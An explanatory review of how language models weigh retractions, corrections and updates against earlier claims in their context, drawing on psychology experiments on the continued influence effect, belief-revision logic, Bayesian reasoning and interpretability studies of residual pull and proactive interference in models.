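# How language models weigh retractions and corrections against earlier claims in their context

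## What a retraction is and how a reader should respond to one

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and computes, piece by piece, how likely each possible continuation is. The text often contains claims that somebody has since taken back: a news report and its erratum, or a wrong figure early in a conversation and the user's apology for it further down. The smallest case fits in three lines:

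> The toll on the Tarrow Bridge is 2 pounds.
>
> Correction: the toll given above is wrong. It is 3 pounds.
>
> What is the toll on the Tarrow Bridge?

A model's *context* is all the text it receives before it answers. Here the context is three lines, but in a working product it can also include retrieved documents, earlier turns of a conversation and stored notes that the software loads into the prompt. The bridge is invented, so the model can't have learned about it in training and must take the answer from the context. If the first line were "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome" instead, the model would also have relevant *parametric knowledge*, which is what it learned in training and can state without finding it in the prompt.

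In an *inter-context conflict*, two pieces of text in the same prompt contradict each other. In a *context-memory conflict*, the prompt contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) takes these terms from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, along with a third, *intra-memory conflict*, in which the model's parametric knowledge produces contradictory answers to differently phrased questions. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces that third kind mainly to contradictions in the training data. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists noise, outdated retrieved documents and deliberate misinformation as causes of inter-context conflict. The list does not include an author taking back a statement, and the survey's categories do not separate this case from a disagreement between two unrelated authors.

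An experimenter can also easily misread a result from the Eiffel Tower example. Suppose the prompt places the tower in Rome, then corrects this to Paris, and the model answers Paris. The model may have followed the correction, or it may have ignored both lines and relied on its training. Using invented facts removes this ambiguity. Correcting towards a false value also removes it, but the model then has to contradict what it learned in training to follow the correction.

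### Retraction, correction, update, contradiction

The second line of the prompt could take several forms, and each asks something different of a reader who trusts it.

| Second line, after "The toll is 2 pounds" | Name | What the reader should then believe |
|---|---|---|
| The toll stated above was a mistake; disregard it. | Retraction | Nothing in particular about the toll |
| The toll stated above was a mistake. It is 3 pounds. | Correction | 3 pounds; the figure of 2 was wrong from the start |
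| The toll rose to 3 pounds in March. | Update | 3 pounds now, 2 pounds until March |
| The toll on the Tarrow Bridge is 3 pounds. | Bare contradiction | Depends on who wrote each line, and when |

The question "What did drivers pay in January?" distinguishes a correction from an update. After the update, the answer is still 2 pounds, and a reader who had discarded the old figure would get it wrong. The bare contradiction includes no instruction about which line to believe. Choosing the later line is often a sensible guess, but it shows only that a model prefers later text. Many experiments on language models use updates or bare contradictions, so they provide only indirect evidence about retractions.

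Logicians have studied the same differences since the 1980s under the name of belief change. The standard framework is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes its three operations. *Expansion* adds a belief without removing any, *contraction* removes a belief, and *revision* adds a belief and removes whichever old ones conflict with it. A retraction calls for contraction and a correction for revision. A standard identity equates revising a set of beliefs K by a statement p with contracting K by not-p and then expanding the result by p.

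K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

A correction therefore includes a retraction, and a reader can do one part without the other, accepting that the toll is 3 pounds while still relying on the earlier figure of 2 pounds. Contraction is also weaker than disbelief, because someone who gives up the belief that the toll is 2 pounds need not believe that it is some other amount.

Contraction is difficult when beliefs are logically connected. Almeida and Casals adapt an example in which John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots. A reader who accepts this infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, then learns that it is not a country and lies in Brazil. These statements cannot all be true, and logic does not determine which one to give up. The men may not be compatriots, or John may have been born somewhere else. AGM theory relies on a ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly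 the reasoner would give them up, but Almeida and Casals note that it offers little guidance on how to obtain that ranking. They add that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case.

An explicit retraction identifies the statement to drop, but not the conclusions the reader has already drawn from it or might draw later.

### What people do with retracted information

People often go on relying on information in their reasoning after someone has retracted it, including people who remember the retraction. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, studied it with a story about a warehouse fire, which they took over from earlier work by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. An earlier conference report, Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, sets out the procedure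 in detail:

1. Sixty-four undergraduates at the University of Michigan read 13 short messages about the fire, one to a page, without turning back.
2. In message 5, two groups learned that a storage closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A control group learned that the closet was empty.
3. One of the two groups read in message 6 that the earlier message was wrong and the closet had been empty. The other group read this only in message 12.
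4. The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and then answered ten questions of fact and ten of inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse the claim. Two last questions checked whether they had noticed a correction.

The researchers counted how often each student referred to the paint and gas as though they had really been there. Students averaged 3.5 such references after the immediate correction and 2.7 after the late one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The control group averaged 1.0. Yet every student in the late group and 91 percent of those in the immediate group recalled the correction, and excluding the few who had forgotten it did not change the pattern of results.

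Johnson and Seifert varied the timing of the correction to test the theory that people draw conclusions from the false report early on and then fail to find and correct them all once the correction arrives. If that were so, the immediate group should have done better, because it had almost no time to conclude anything. It did not, so Johnson and Seifert argue that readers return to the discredited report *after* the correction, when they need a cause for the explosions and the fumes. The argument is strong but indirect, because they did not measure what students had inferred before reading the correction. The control group's score of 1.0 shows that some students thought of paint or gas without ever reading about them. Without that baseline, an experimenter would have attributed every such mention to the false report.

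The message that the closet was empty denied the paint and offered no other cause, so it was a retraction of that explanation for the fire. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, compared it with a correction that did supply a cause, the discovery of gasoline-soaked rags that pointed to arson. Students who read only the denial made 4.14 inferences on average that fit the paint-and-gas story, about the same as the 4.32 made by students who read no denial. Students who also read about the rags made 2.60, closer to the 2.10 in a group that read about arson and never about paint. The replacement cause had less effect on whether the paint and gas came to mind. Students mentioned them directly 3.25 times with the rags and 3.71 times without, compared with 0.29 times in the arson-only group.

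A companion experiment in the same paper moved the paint and gas to a shop across the street, where they could not explain the fire. Most students remembered that they were there, but few used them to explain anything. This suggests that a retracted claim must fill a gap in the story, not just be mentioned, to keep influencing readers' explanations. The 1994 article reports the same pattern over a longer series of experiments.

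Warnings help as well, up to a point. In one test 125 psychology students read 14 statements about a minibus accident. An early statement identified the passengers as elderly people on their way back to a nursing home, and a later one denied that they were elderly. Students who never saw the denial referred to elderly passengers 5.06 times on average, and those who saw it 4.04 times, a difference too small to be statistically significant. A general warning, read beforehand, that news reports sometimes go out unchecked brought the average to 3.36. A specific warning that described the continued influence effect and gave examples brought it to 2.12, about as low as telling readers who the passengers really were (college hockey players, 2.22). A second experiment combined the specific warning with the hockey players and got 1.04. A group that had read about hockey players from the start never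 once mentioned old people, so even that last 1.04 came from the retracted statement. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* likewise describes the effect as one that outlasts prior warnings. Restating the falsehood inside the correction, by contrast, seems to do little harm, judging by three online experiments in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*

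According to Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, a retraction usually reduces people's reliance on a false report, but not to the level of people who never read it. Results are less consistent for claims about people. In *Did he or didn’t he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked participants to form an impression of a fictitious man from a list of his actions, which included kicking his dog hard in the head, and then retracted that item for some of them. The retracted item had a lingering influence in one of the three experiments. In the other two, participants discounted it completely, and an earlier study with a different rating method had found no effect in four experiments.

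Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, got a clearer result from mock social media posts. Candidates accused of misconduct in one post and cleared in a second still received lower ratings than candidates nobody had accused. The immediate difference was about half a standard deviation in both experiments, and in the second experiment a smaller difference remained two days later. The gap also remained when the analysis included only cases where participants correctly recognised which posts they had seen. Nobody has yet explained why retractions work better for people accused of kicking a dog than for politicians. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest looking at the kind of misinformation and at what else people know about the person's social group.

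### When lingering belief is reasonable

It is tempting to treat all of this as error. *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* objects that this assumes too much, because a reader has to ask how reliable the two sources are and whether the second depends on the first. Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, develop the objection using Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The rule is simplest in odds:

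odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader initially gives a 10 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that someone stored paint carelessly in the warehouse. A report then arrives that is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. Next, an independent witness denies the claim. Such a denial is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so the odds fall to 1 to 3, or 25 percent. The reader believes the witness is fairly reliable and has correctly accounted for the denial, but is still more suspicious than at the start.

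Instead of the witness, the reader might get proof that the reporter made the report up. An invented report is just as likely to appear whether or not anyone stored paint carelessly, so its likelihood ratio was 1 all along. The reader therefore removes the factor of 9 and goes back to 10 percent.

| What the reader has learned | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The report (odds × 9) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
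| The report and an independent denial (÷ 3) | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| The report and a denial the owner would issue in any case (÷ 1) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The report and a very reliable denial (÷ 27) | 1 to 27 | under 4% |
| The report and proof that the reporter invented it | 1 to 9 | 10% |

A denial leaves a reader's belief in a claim higher than it was before the report if the denial is weaker evidence than the report, and lower if it is stronger. Proof that the reporter invented the report returns belief to its starting point, because it removes the report as evidence without adding any evidence against the claim. This is the numerical counterpart of contraction. A reader who instead drops their belief to zero has overcorrected, since the claim was possible before the report.

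Still giving a retracted claim some weight is therefore an error only when the retraction cancels the original evidence. It does in the toll prompt, where the only support for the figure of 2 pounds was the writer's word, and the same writer took it back. If anything, 2 pounds should now be *less* probable than if nobody had mentioned it, since the writer has specifically ruled it out. But when a web page contradicts an earlier one from an unrelated publisher, a reader may be right to give the earlier page some weight, and an experimenter who always counted that as a failure would be penalizing good judgment.

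On the current evidence, I think this only partly excuses the students in Michigan, because the size of the effect is hard to justify. In the 1993 experiment, the bare denial hardly changed inferences. That would be reasonable only if the denial carried almost no information, which is hard to believe of an official message about a closet that investigators could inspect. The comparison is rough, because counts of inferences are not probabilities.

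Trust in the source of a retraction clearly affects how people respond to it. Ecker and Antonio varied who issued the retraction and found that retractions from untrustworthy sources had no effect, while the source's expertise made no difference. But they also found that the original claim continued to influence participants substantially after retractions they rated as highly credible, which disbelief in the retraction cannot easily explain. Desai and colleagues found that their 101 participants on average accepted the assumptions under which lingering belief is rational, and lowered their trust in sources that contradicted each other, but very few individuals carried out the full Bayesian calculation. Bayes' rule is better supported as a guide to what a reader *should* end up believing than as a description of how people reason.

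### Why a later sentence does not delete an earlier one

The students had to work from memory, whereas a language model has the whole text in its context when it answers. It is therefore doubtful that the explanations for the students' behaviour apply to models, even where the behaviour looks similar.

Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes several lists of numbers for each one, layer upon layer. It combines information across tokens by *attention*. At each new token the network computes a query, compares it with a key that it has stored for every earlier token, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then mixes in the stored contents of the earlier tokens in those proportions. In the standard formula the weight on token *i* is

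exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

where q is the query, k a key, d their length, and the sum runs over all tokens up to the current one.

Information in such a network flows only forward, so the correction in the second line cannot change the numbers already computed for "2 pounds" in the first. Every later token can still draw on those numbers, including the one at which the model begins its answer. Because the exponential never reaches zero, attention can make the old figure's weight tiny but cannot remove it. A model that handles the correction well has learned to give more weight to the new figure, or to use the words "is wrong" to cancel the old figure's effect later in the computation.

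Some of what a model learns in training may favor the earlier claim over its correction. *Where Knowledge Collides* mentions induction heads, attention components that appear when a model learns from its context. An induction head looks for an earlier place where the current words occurred and raises the probability of whatever followed them there. In the toll prompt, a model that starts its reply with "The toll on the Tarrow Bridge is" has repeated the start of the first line word for word, and the next words in that line were "2 pounds". Experiments are needed to find out whether this mechanism makes a practical difference, and how much influence a figure generally keeps after it is corrected.

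Experimenters look for that pull at three levels. The simplest is the stated answer, where they ask for the toll and see whether the model gives 2 or 3. The second is the probability the model assigns to each figure before it answers. Even when the model answers 3 every time, the old figure may still be several times more probable than it would be if the prompt had never contained it. The third is inference or decision, where the question doesn't mention the toll but the answer depends on it.

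The three can occur separately, as they do in people. When Johnson and Seifert asked the students in their 1993 study directly what had caused the fire, 13.1 percent blamed the paint and gas. But 64.5 percent of the same students, some of whom had read no correction, referred to the paint and gas at least once in their other answers as though they had been present. A model would do the equivalent if it gave the toll as 3 pounds when asked, then told a driver crossing the bridge and back that 4 pounds would be enough, which relies on the earlier toll of 2 pounds.

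## Probability tests of an explicitly corrected statement

To measure how much an old figure still influences a model after a correction, an experimenter needs a second prompt that applies the same figure to something else. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, made this comparison in nine open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

| Prompt | Earlier statement | Later statement |
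|---|---|---|
| Corrected | The meeting is on Thursday. | Correction: The meeting is on Monday. |
| Control | The dinner is on Thursday. | Correction: The meeting is on Monday. |

Both prompts end with the unfinished sentence "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding measured the probability of each day as the next word. The 200 items come from ten templates, which cover topics such as start times, favourite colours, professions and cities of residence. Each template has five subjects and two pairs of values, and every pair appears in both orders, so a general bias towards Monday cancels out. The facts are invented, so the models can't answer from what they learned in training.

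The measure is a difference between two log-odds:

M = log P(old value) − log P(correct value)

R = M in the corrected prompt − M in the control

The *residual pull*, R, is how much more probable the old value remains, relative to the correct one, than if nobody had said it about the meeting. It is measured in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Eight of the nine models showed a pull of 0.6 to 2.3 nats towards the old value, each in at least nine of the ten templates. The ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from it.

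| Model | Pull (nats) | Odds of the old value multiplied by | If the control favours the correct value 20 to 1, the corrected prompt favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.26 | 9.6 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.17 | 8.8 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.88 | 6.6 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.79 | 6.0 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.65 | 5.2 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.57 | 4.8 | 4.2 to 1 |
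| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.35 | 3.9 | 5.2 to 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.56 | 1.8 | 11 to 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −2.23 | 0.11 | 186 to 1 |

The last column assumes control odds of 20 to 1 for Monday over Thursday, to show how the pull would affect an answer. Under this assumption, every model still assigns Monday a higher probability than Thursday. The old value, Thursday, becomes more probable only when the pull exceeds the logarithm of the control odds, which is 3.0 nats for 20 to 1. At control odds of 5 to 1, the threshold would be 1.6 nats, and five of the nine models would answer Thursday.

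Ding reports R for each model but neither of the M values behind it, so readers cannot work out how often the old value was more probable than the new one. Ding nevertheless writes in the discussion that eight of nine models "still prefer a value after it has been corrected". The measurements support only the weaker claim that the old value is more probable than it is in the control.

### What the comparison leaves open

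Seven of the nine models are base models, trained only to continue text. The other two were also trained to follow instructions, and their results went in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the only model that responded as a trusting reader should. Its base version has a pull of 1.35 nats, so the instruction training probably made the difference. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also trained to follow instructions and still has a pull of 1.79 nats.

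The pull is also harder to call an error in a base model, because such a model predicts what people write next, and someone who has written the wrong day once may well write it again. Ding gave the models plain text, without the formatting that marks whose turn it is in a chat, so even the two instruction-trained models were not used as they would be in a product. Ding tested no closed commercial models, because the analysis needs exact probabilities and access to a model's internal states.

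The "Correction" in the control doesn't correct anything. After reading that the dinner is on Thursday, a model could take the second sentence to mean that the writer had confused the dinner with the meeting. If this odd wording makes the model less sure of Monday, the measured pull will be too small. The control also gives Thursday to another event, and if that makes Thursday less likely for the meeting, the measured pull will be too large. Comparing the control with a prompt containing only the Monday sentence would help to show whether either effect occurs.

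A bare contradiction, with both sentences about the meeting but no "Correction" between them, would also be a useful control. Without it, the experiment can't show how much the word affects the earlier sentence's pull. The pull could be the same after any two conflicting statements, or the word could be removing most of a much larger pull.

### A parallel case from grammar

The overridden statements come from a side experiment in a paper about *garden-path sentences*, which lead a reader into a wrong grammatical analysis. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer seems to be what the man hunted until "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. This resembles a retraction because the reader has to give up an interpretation, though nobody has asserted anything false.

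Ding tested whether the abandoned reading affects the next sentence. After the garden path came an unrelated fragment about a nurse and a baby, and Ding compared the probability of "While the nurse washed the baby," with that of "While the nurse washed, the baby". The version with the later comma makes the baby the object of "washed", just as the deer had seemed to be the object of "hunted". The missing comma in the garden path might influence this choice by itself, and so might the verb. Ding therefore used four versions of the opening sentence and subtracted:

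A = (hunted, no comma − slept, no comma) − (hunted, comma − slept, comma)

"Slept" cannot take an object, so the wrong analysis arises only when "hunted" is used and the comma is missing. Across 22 models, A averaged 0.72 nats, which is 76 percent of the effect of a sentence in which the man really did hunt the deer. A was reliably above zero in 21 of the models. The effect also appeared in text the models wrote themselves, where an object followed the verb 5 percentage points more often.

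To find out which words carry the effect, Ding used *activation patching*, which replaces a model's internal numbers at chosen words with those from a different prompt. Attention doesn't reach later words, so the numbers for "the deer" are fixed before the model reads "ran". Ding replaced them with the numbers from the version with a comma, where the deer is a subject from the start. Only 37 percent of the effect remained on average over nine models, and about 1 percent in the two largest. When Ding instead replaced the numbers for "ran into the woods", the whole effect remained on average. The models had processed words that settled the right analysis, yet they still used the wrong one, stored at the noun, when processing later text. When Ding inserted numbers for "the deer" from another context that also made it an object, 70 to 111 percent of the effect remained, so the replacement alone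 does not explain the loss.

Ding expected corrected statements to work in the same way. To test this, Ding put the label "Mistake:" before the old statement in one version of the prompt, so that the statement is already marked as wrong when the model reads it. Ding then inserted the numbers for the statement from this version into the ordinary corrected prompt. The prediction failed, because 72 to 108 percent of the pull remained in the eight models that showed a pull. The paper's list of predictions fixed in advance omits this one, although Ding describes the list as complete and mentions the failure elsewhere.

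Putting "Mistake:" before the statement changed the balance between the two values by less than 0.6 nats in seven of the eight models. The patch therefore had little to transfer, and its failure is limited evidence about where the old value is stored. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the label changed the balance by 2.04 nats. Replacing the numbers for the statement in that model left 72 percent of the pull, while replacing those for the whole context removed it. This suggests that the words after the statement matter, at least in this model.

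### How the old value reaches the answer

There are two ways for "Thursday" to influence the answer. The position where the answer begins can attend to the old statement directly. Alternatively, the words of the correction can attend to it, store something about it in their own numbers, and pass that on. *Attention knockout* separates the two by cutting links:

1. The experimenter chooses which links to cut, for example those from the answer back to the old statement.
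2. In every layer, the experimenter sets the attention weight on these links to zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they again add up to one.
3. The model computes the probabilities for the corrected prompt and the control again, which gives a new pull.
4. Dividing the new pull by the original one gives the fraction retained. A value near 1 means that the pull did not need those links, and a value near 0 means that it did.

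As a check, Ding cut the links from the answer to the correcting sentence. The pull grew in all nine models, as expected when a model cannot use the correction. The results of the two informative cuts follow.

| Model | Fraction of the pull left when the answer cannot read the old statement | Fraction left when the other later words cannot read it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.64 | 0.21 |
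| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.08 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.48 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −3.02 | 2.90 |

Ding describes the last column as blocking "all later positions", but the answer position must still have had access to the old statement. The corrected prompt and the control differ only in that statement, so if no later position had access to it, the pull would be zero in every model.

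In the top five models, the old value, "Thursday", influences the answer through the words in between, including the correction itself, even without direct attention from the answer to "Thursday". This is plausibly because a model needs information about the earlier statement to interpret "Correction:", and its representations of the correction's words then retain some of that information. Ding counts six such models. By elimination, the sixth is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the paper gives no knockout figures for it, and it shows no bias towards the old value that would need explaining.

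Ding classes the other three models as reading the old statement directly. Qwen2.5-7B is a clear case. Llama-3.1-70B looks mixed, because cutting the answer's own links halves the pull, but cutting those of the words in between removes it. The fractions for Qwen2.5-32B are large because its initial pull was only 0.56 nats. Cutting the answer's own links changed that to about −1.7, while cutting those of the words in between raised it from 0.56 to about 1.6. This fits direct reading, with the later words weakening the old value's pull.

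Experiments on updates suggest a similar competition when the model answers. *When Context Changes* (2026) examined cases where a small model, Pythia-160M, answered with an outdated value. In one of its attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel, the weight on the current value fell from 0.75 when the model answered correctly to 0.40 when it made this error. In another head, it fell from 0.57 to 0.08. The information the heads passed on from the words they attended to hardly changed, so the problem was where they attended. But removing the heads that favour the current value caused no more of these errors than removing random heads, so the model does not depend on those heads alone.

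A model might avoid the competition by rewriting its record of a situation as soon as something changes. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) tested for this with stories about boxes that swap contents. According to *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026), the model worked out the new contents of the relevant box when the question came, instead of re-encoding every box after a swap. The words describing the swap contain a record of the new state that a separately trained reader can recover, but the original model does not use it. A swap is an update rather than a correction, but a model that waits until the question to work out the new value still has the old one available when it answers.

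### Taking a claim back without replacing it

All of Ding's items supply the right value. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested a retraction that does not give the right answer, using seven instruction-trained open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The test used 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, and 500 from the harder MMLU-Pro. In each conversation, a user pushed the same wrong option three times, first as a guess and finally as definitely correct, and the model answered after each push. After a half-hearted request to ignore this preference, the user withdrew the claim: "I was wrong earlier. My previous claim about the answer was incorrect."

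Shnaidman compared the probability of the wrong option with its probability in a fresh conversation. A model counted as recovered on a benchmark if it met five conditions. For example, the wrong option's probability had to be within 0.025 of its original value, and accuracy could be no more than one percentage point lower. After the retraction, 2 of the 14 model-benchmark pairs met all five conditions.

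That test is strict, so a retraction can fail it and still have some effect. A closely related message gives a better idea of the size of the effect. When the user asked the model to ignore the earlier preference completely, which also restored 2 of the 14 pairs, the wrong option had an average probability of 0.404, compared with 0.101 in a fresh conversation. It was the model's top answer 41 percent of the time, a kind of result that Ding's figures cannot show. Even options with an initial average probability of 0.0001 rose to 0.23.

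The results varied widely between models. Gemma-2-2B gave the wrong option 0.734 more probability than before on MMLU-Pro, while Llama-3.1-8B gave it slightly less than before on TruthfulQA. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exception in Ding's experiment with a wrong meeting day, recovered almost fully on TruthfulQA but still gave the wrong option 0.262 more probability than before on the hard questions of MMLU-Pro.

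These numbers reflect more than the effect of the user's claim, because the conversation also contains the model's own wrong answers. Shnaidman acknowledges that the design cannot separate the user's influence from the model's tendency to stay consistent with those answers. Some control conversations come closer to separating the two by mentioning the wrong option once, without any pushing, before the same question.

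| What the conversation contained before the final question | Average probability of the wrong option |
|---|---|
| Nothing about it | 0.099 |
| A remark that a previous user claimed it, and that this is not evidence | 0.147 |
| A statement that it is unsupported or incorrect | 0.173 |
| A remark that some people mention it | 0.265 |
| Three pushes by the user | 0.404 |

A single sentence calling an option incorrect therefore raised the option's probability compared with saying nothing, when it should have lowered it. The effect was about a quarter the size of the effect of the three pushes.

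*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found something similar in two reasoning models. It told them which option an independent predictor had chosen and varied the predictor's stated success rate. With four options and a success rate of 25 percent, the prediction carries no information, because the predictor is equally likely to name any option, whichever is correct. At 0 percent, the named option must be wrong. Both models still shifted substantially towards the named option in both cases. They also shifted further towards it at a stated 1 percent than at 5 percent, so they were not simply discounting the prediction too little.

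Mentioning an option does not always make it more probable. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to say a certain word. The instruction made the word more probable in 27 percent of the cases where the model then said it, and in 13 percent of those where it didn't. So most failures occurred because the instruction didn't lower the word's probability enough, not because it raised it.

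*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) offers a mechanism that fits this. When a sentence contains a negation, attention heads that supported the original answer attend to it less, and other parts of the network promote alternatives. Together, these changes can be too small to change the model's answer. If the text does not name an alternative, the model has to find one itself, which may be why retractions worked so poorly on MMLU-Pro, where the models knew fewer of the answers.

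Shnaidman also kept the whole conversation in place and added a passage built from the benchmark's own answer and labelled as trusted evidence. Accuracy rose from 37 to 93 percent, and the probability of the wrong option fell from 0.404 to 0.045. This resembles the finding that, for people, a replacement explanation works better than a bare denial. However, the test does not isolate the effect of the replacement, because the passage was also presented as authoritative and came with an instruction to use it.

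### Adding a correction or removing the text

Ding concludes that appending a correction is a weaker intervention than removing the text it corrects. For the pull, this is true almost by definition, because the control stands for a prompt in which nobody placed the meeting on Thursday, and a positive pull means that the correction failed to return the model to that baseline. But Ding did not test a prompt with the old statement removed. Ding also links the conclusion to the finding that models rarely retract their own mistakes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) does report that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters retracted between 1.5 and 26 percent of their wrong answers, but this concerns whether a model will volunteer a retraction, not whether it accepts one.

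In Shnaidman's comparison, deleting the conversation restored all 14 pairs, while the retraction restored 2. Deletion leaves the same question that the model saw in the fresh conversation, so the perfect score is expected. Partial deletion is more informative. In the five worst-affected pairs, the wrong option's excess probability was 0.462 with all three pushes in place and 0.408 without the strongest. It was still 0.278 with only the weakest push left, in which the user says the answer "might be" the wrong option. Removing all three reduced it to 0.001.

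Even so, an appended correction can work better than deletion if it contains the answer. With trusted evidence added, the wrong option had a probability of 0.045, compared with 0.101 in a fresh conversation. Deletion can only return a model to its original answer, which doesn't help if that answer was wrong. Shnaidman does not report results for the same evidence with and without the pushes, a comparison that would isolate the harm from leaving the old text in place.

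Deletion can also backfire when the error came from the model. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied small agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. When a call fails, the software normally leaves it in the context along with an error message. In six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, this record raised the log-probability of the model writing the same call again by 17 nats on average. The 17 nats are summed over the whole call, at about 1 nat per token, so they aren't comparable with Ding's pull on a single value. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

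Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the context. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83 percent of the effect remained. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference to the probability.

Deletion can lead a model to repeat its own errors, even though the evidence above suggests it should help. When Gumaan tested a half-billion-parameter model on 24 tasks, deleting failed calls raised the share of failures that exactly repeated an earlier one from 31 to 80 percent. The model always chose the most probable next word, so with the failed call gone, it had the same context as before and wrote the same call. Random sampling would have introduced some variety. Deleting a model's own error removes only the evidence that it was an error, whereas deleting a user's false statement removes the source of the error.

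Rewriting the old text is a compromise between the two. Shnaidman replaced the pushes with a neutral summary describing the user's claims as unverified, which restored 11 of the 14 pairs. Gumaan replaced each failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong, and the log probability of repeating the call fell by 13 nats. In the 24 tasks, exact repeats dropped from 31 to 16 percent, which could be due to chance, and the agent did not complete more tasks.

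## Recall tests in which a value is updated many times

Ding's corrected prompts contained one old value and one new one. A patient's chart or a project log can contain dozens of old values for the same item, all of which remain in the context when a model answers. Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when earlier values of an item make its latest value harder to recall, and *retroactive interference* when later values make an earlier one harder to recall.

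Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a classic test of proactive interference for language models. The model reads a stream of pairs, each consisting of a key, which names a category, and a value from that category. A later pair with the same key replaces the earlier value. A small stream with three keys could look like this:

> tool: chisel; fruit: plum; river: Oder; fruit: fig; tool: rasp; river: Tagus; tool: awl; fruit: quince; river: Loire
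>
> What is the current value of each key?

The right answers are awl, quince and Loire. A model that answers "fig" for the fruit has returned an outdated value for the right key. The real streams had 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each, so the longest contained 18,400 pairs. Wang and Sun shuffled the pairs so that no key came twice in a row, and listed the keys before and after the stream.

Each new pair updates the value but isn't labeled as an update. No pair marks "plum" as a mistake, and the words are arbitrary, so a model has no reason to find "plum" more believable than "quince". A wrong answer therefore shows that the model failed to identify the current value, not that it disbelieved a correction.

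### How accuracy falls

Wang and Sun tested models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models available by May 2025. Accuracy fell in all of them, and the fall was roughly *log-linear*, meaning each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The largest and mid-sized models began with perfect accuracy. At 400 updates, the largest models were still relatively accurate, but all except one of the mid-sized models had dropped to zero.

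More updates also make the prompt longer, which alone could explain the fall in accuracy. To check this, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied how many keys the model had to report at once. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two keys and right less than 5 percent of the time with 46. Only the number of keys to report changed, so neither the prompt's length nor the number of old values per key can explain the difference.

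*When Context Changes* controls for length better by comparing prompts of equal length with and without overwritten values. Without overwritten values, Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect. With two overwritten values of the variable in question, its accuracy was 91 percent in 20-line prompts and 70 percent in 80-line prompts. With eight, its accuracy was 51 and 38 percent, respectively. So overwritten values cause the errors, and longer prompts make these errors more frequent.

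The problem also appears with a single key and a short prompt. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) repeatedly changed one attribute of one person, such as mood or occupation, in prompts of at most a few hundred tokens. Phi-3.5-mini gave the latest value 62 percent of the time after 8 values, and Mistral-7B did so 44 percent of the time after 16. Qwen2.5-7B stayed at or above 96 percent with up to 32 values and fell to 81 percent at 64. The same model did far worse with eight old values in *When Context Changes*, so the point at which a model starts to fail depends heavily on the material.

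Accuracy also depends on *quantization*, which many operators use to save memory by storing a model's parameters with less numerical precision. In the same tests, going from 16 to 4 bits per parameter lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81 to 68 percent, Mistral-7B's from 44 to 37 and Phi-3.5-mini's from 62 to 54. Averaged over all conditions, accuracy changed by no more than about three points, and Phi-3.5-mini's rose, so this loss could easily go unnoticed on a general benchmark.

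### Which wrong value comes back

According to Wang and Sun, the typical error changes as updates accumulate. With few updates, a model's wrong answers are usually values from just before the last one. With more updates, they are much older values. With the most updates, the model increasingly gives words that never appeared in the stream, and many of its other errors are values from the first few updates.

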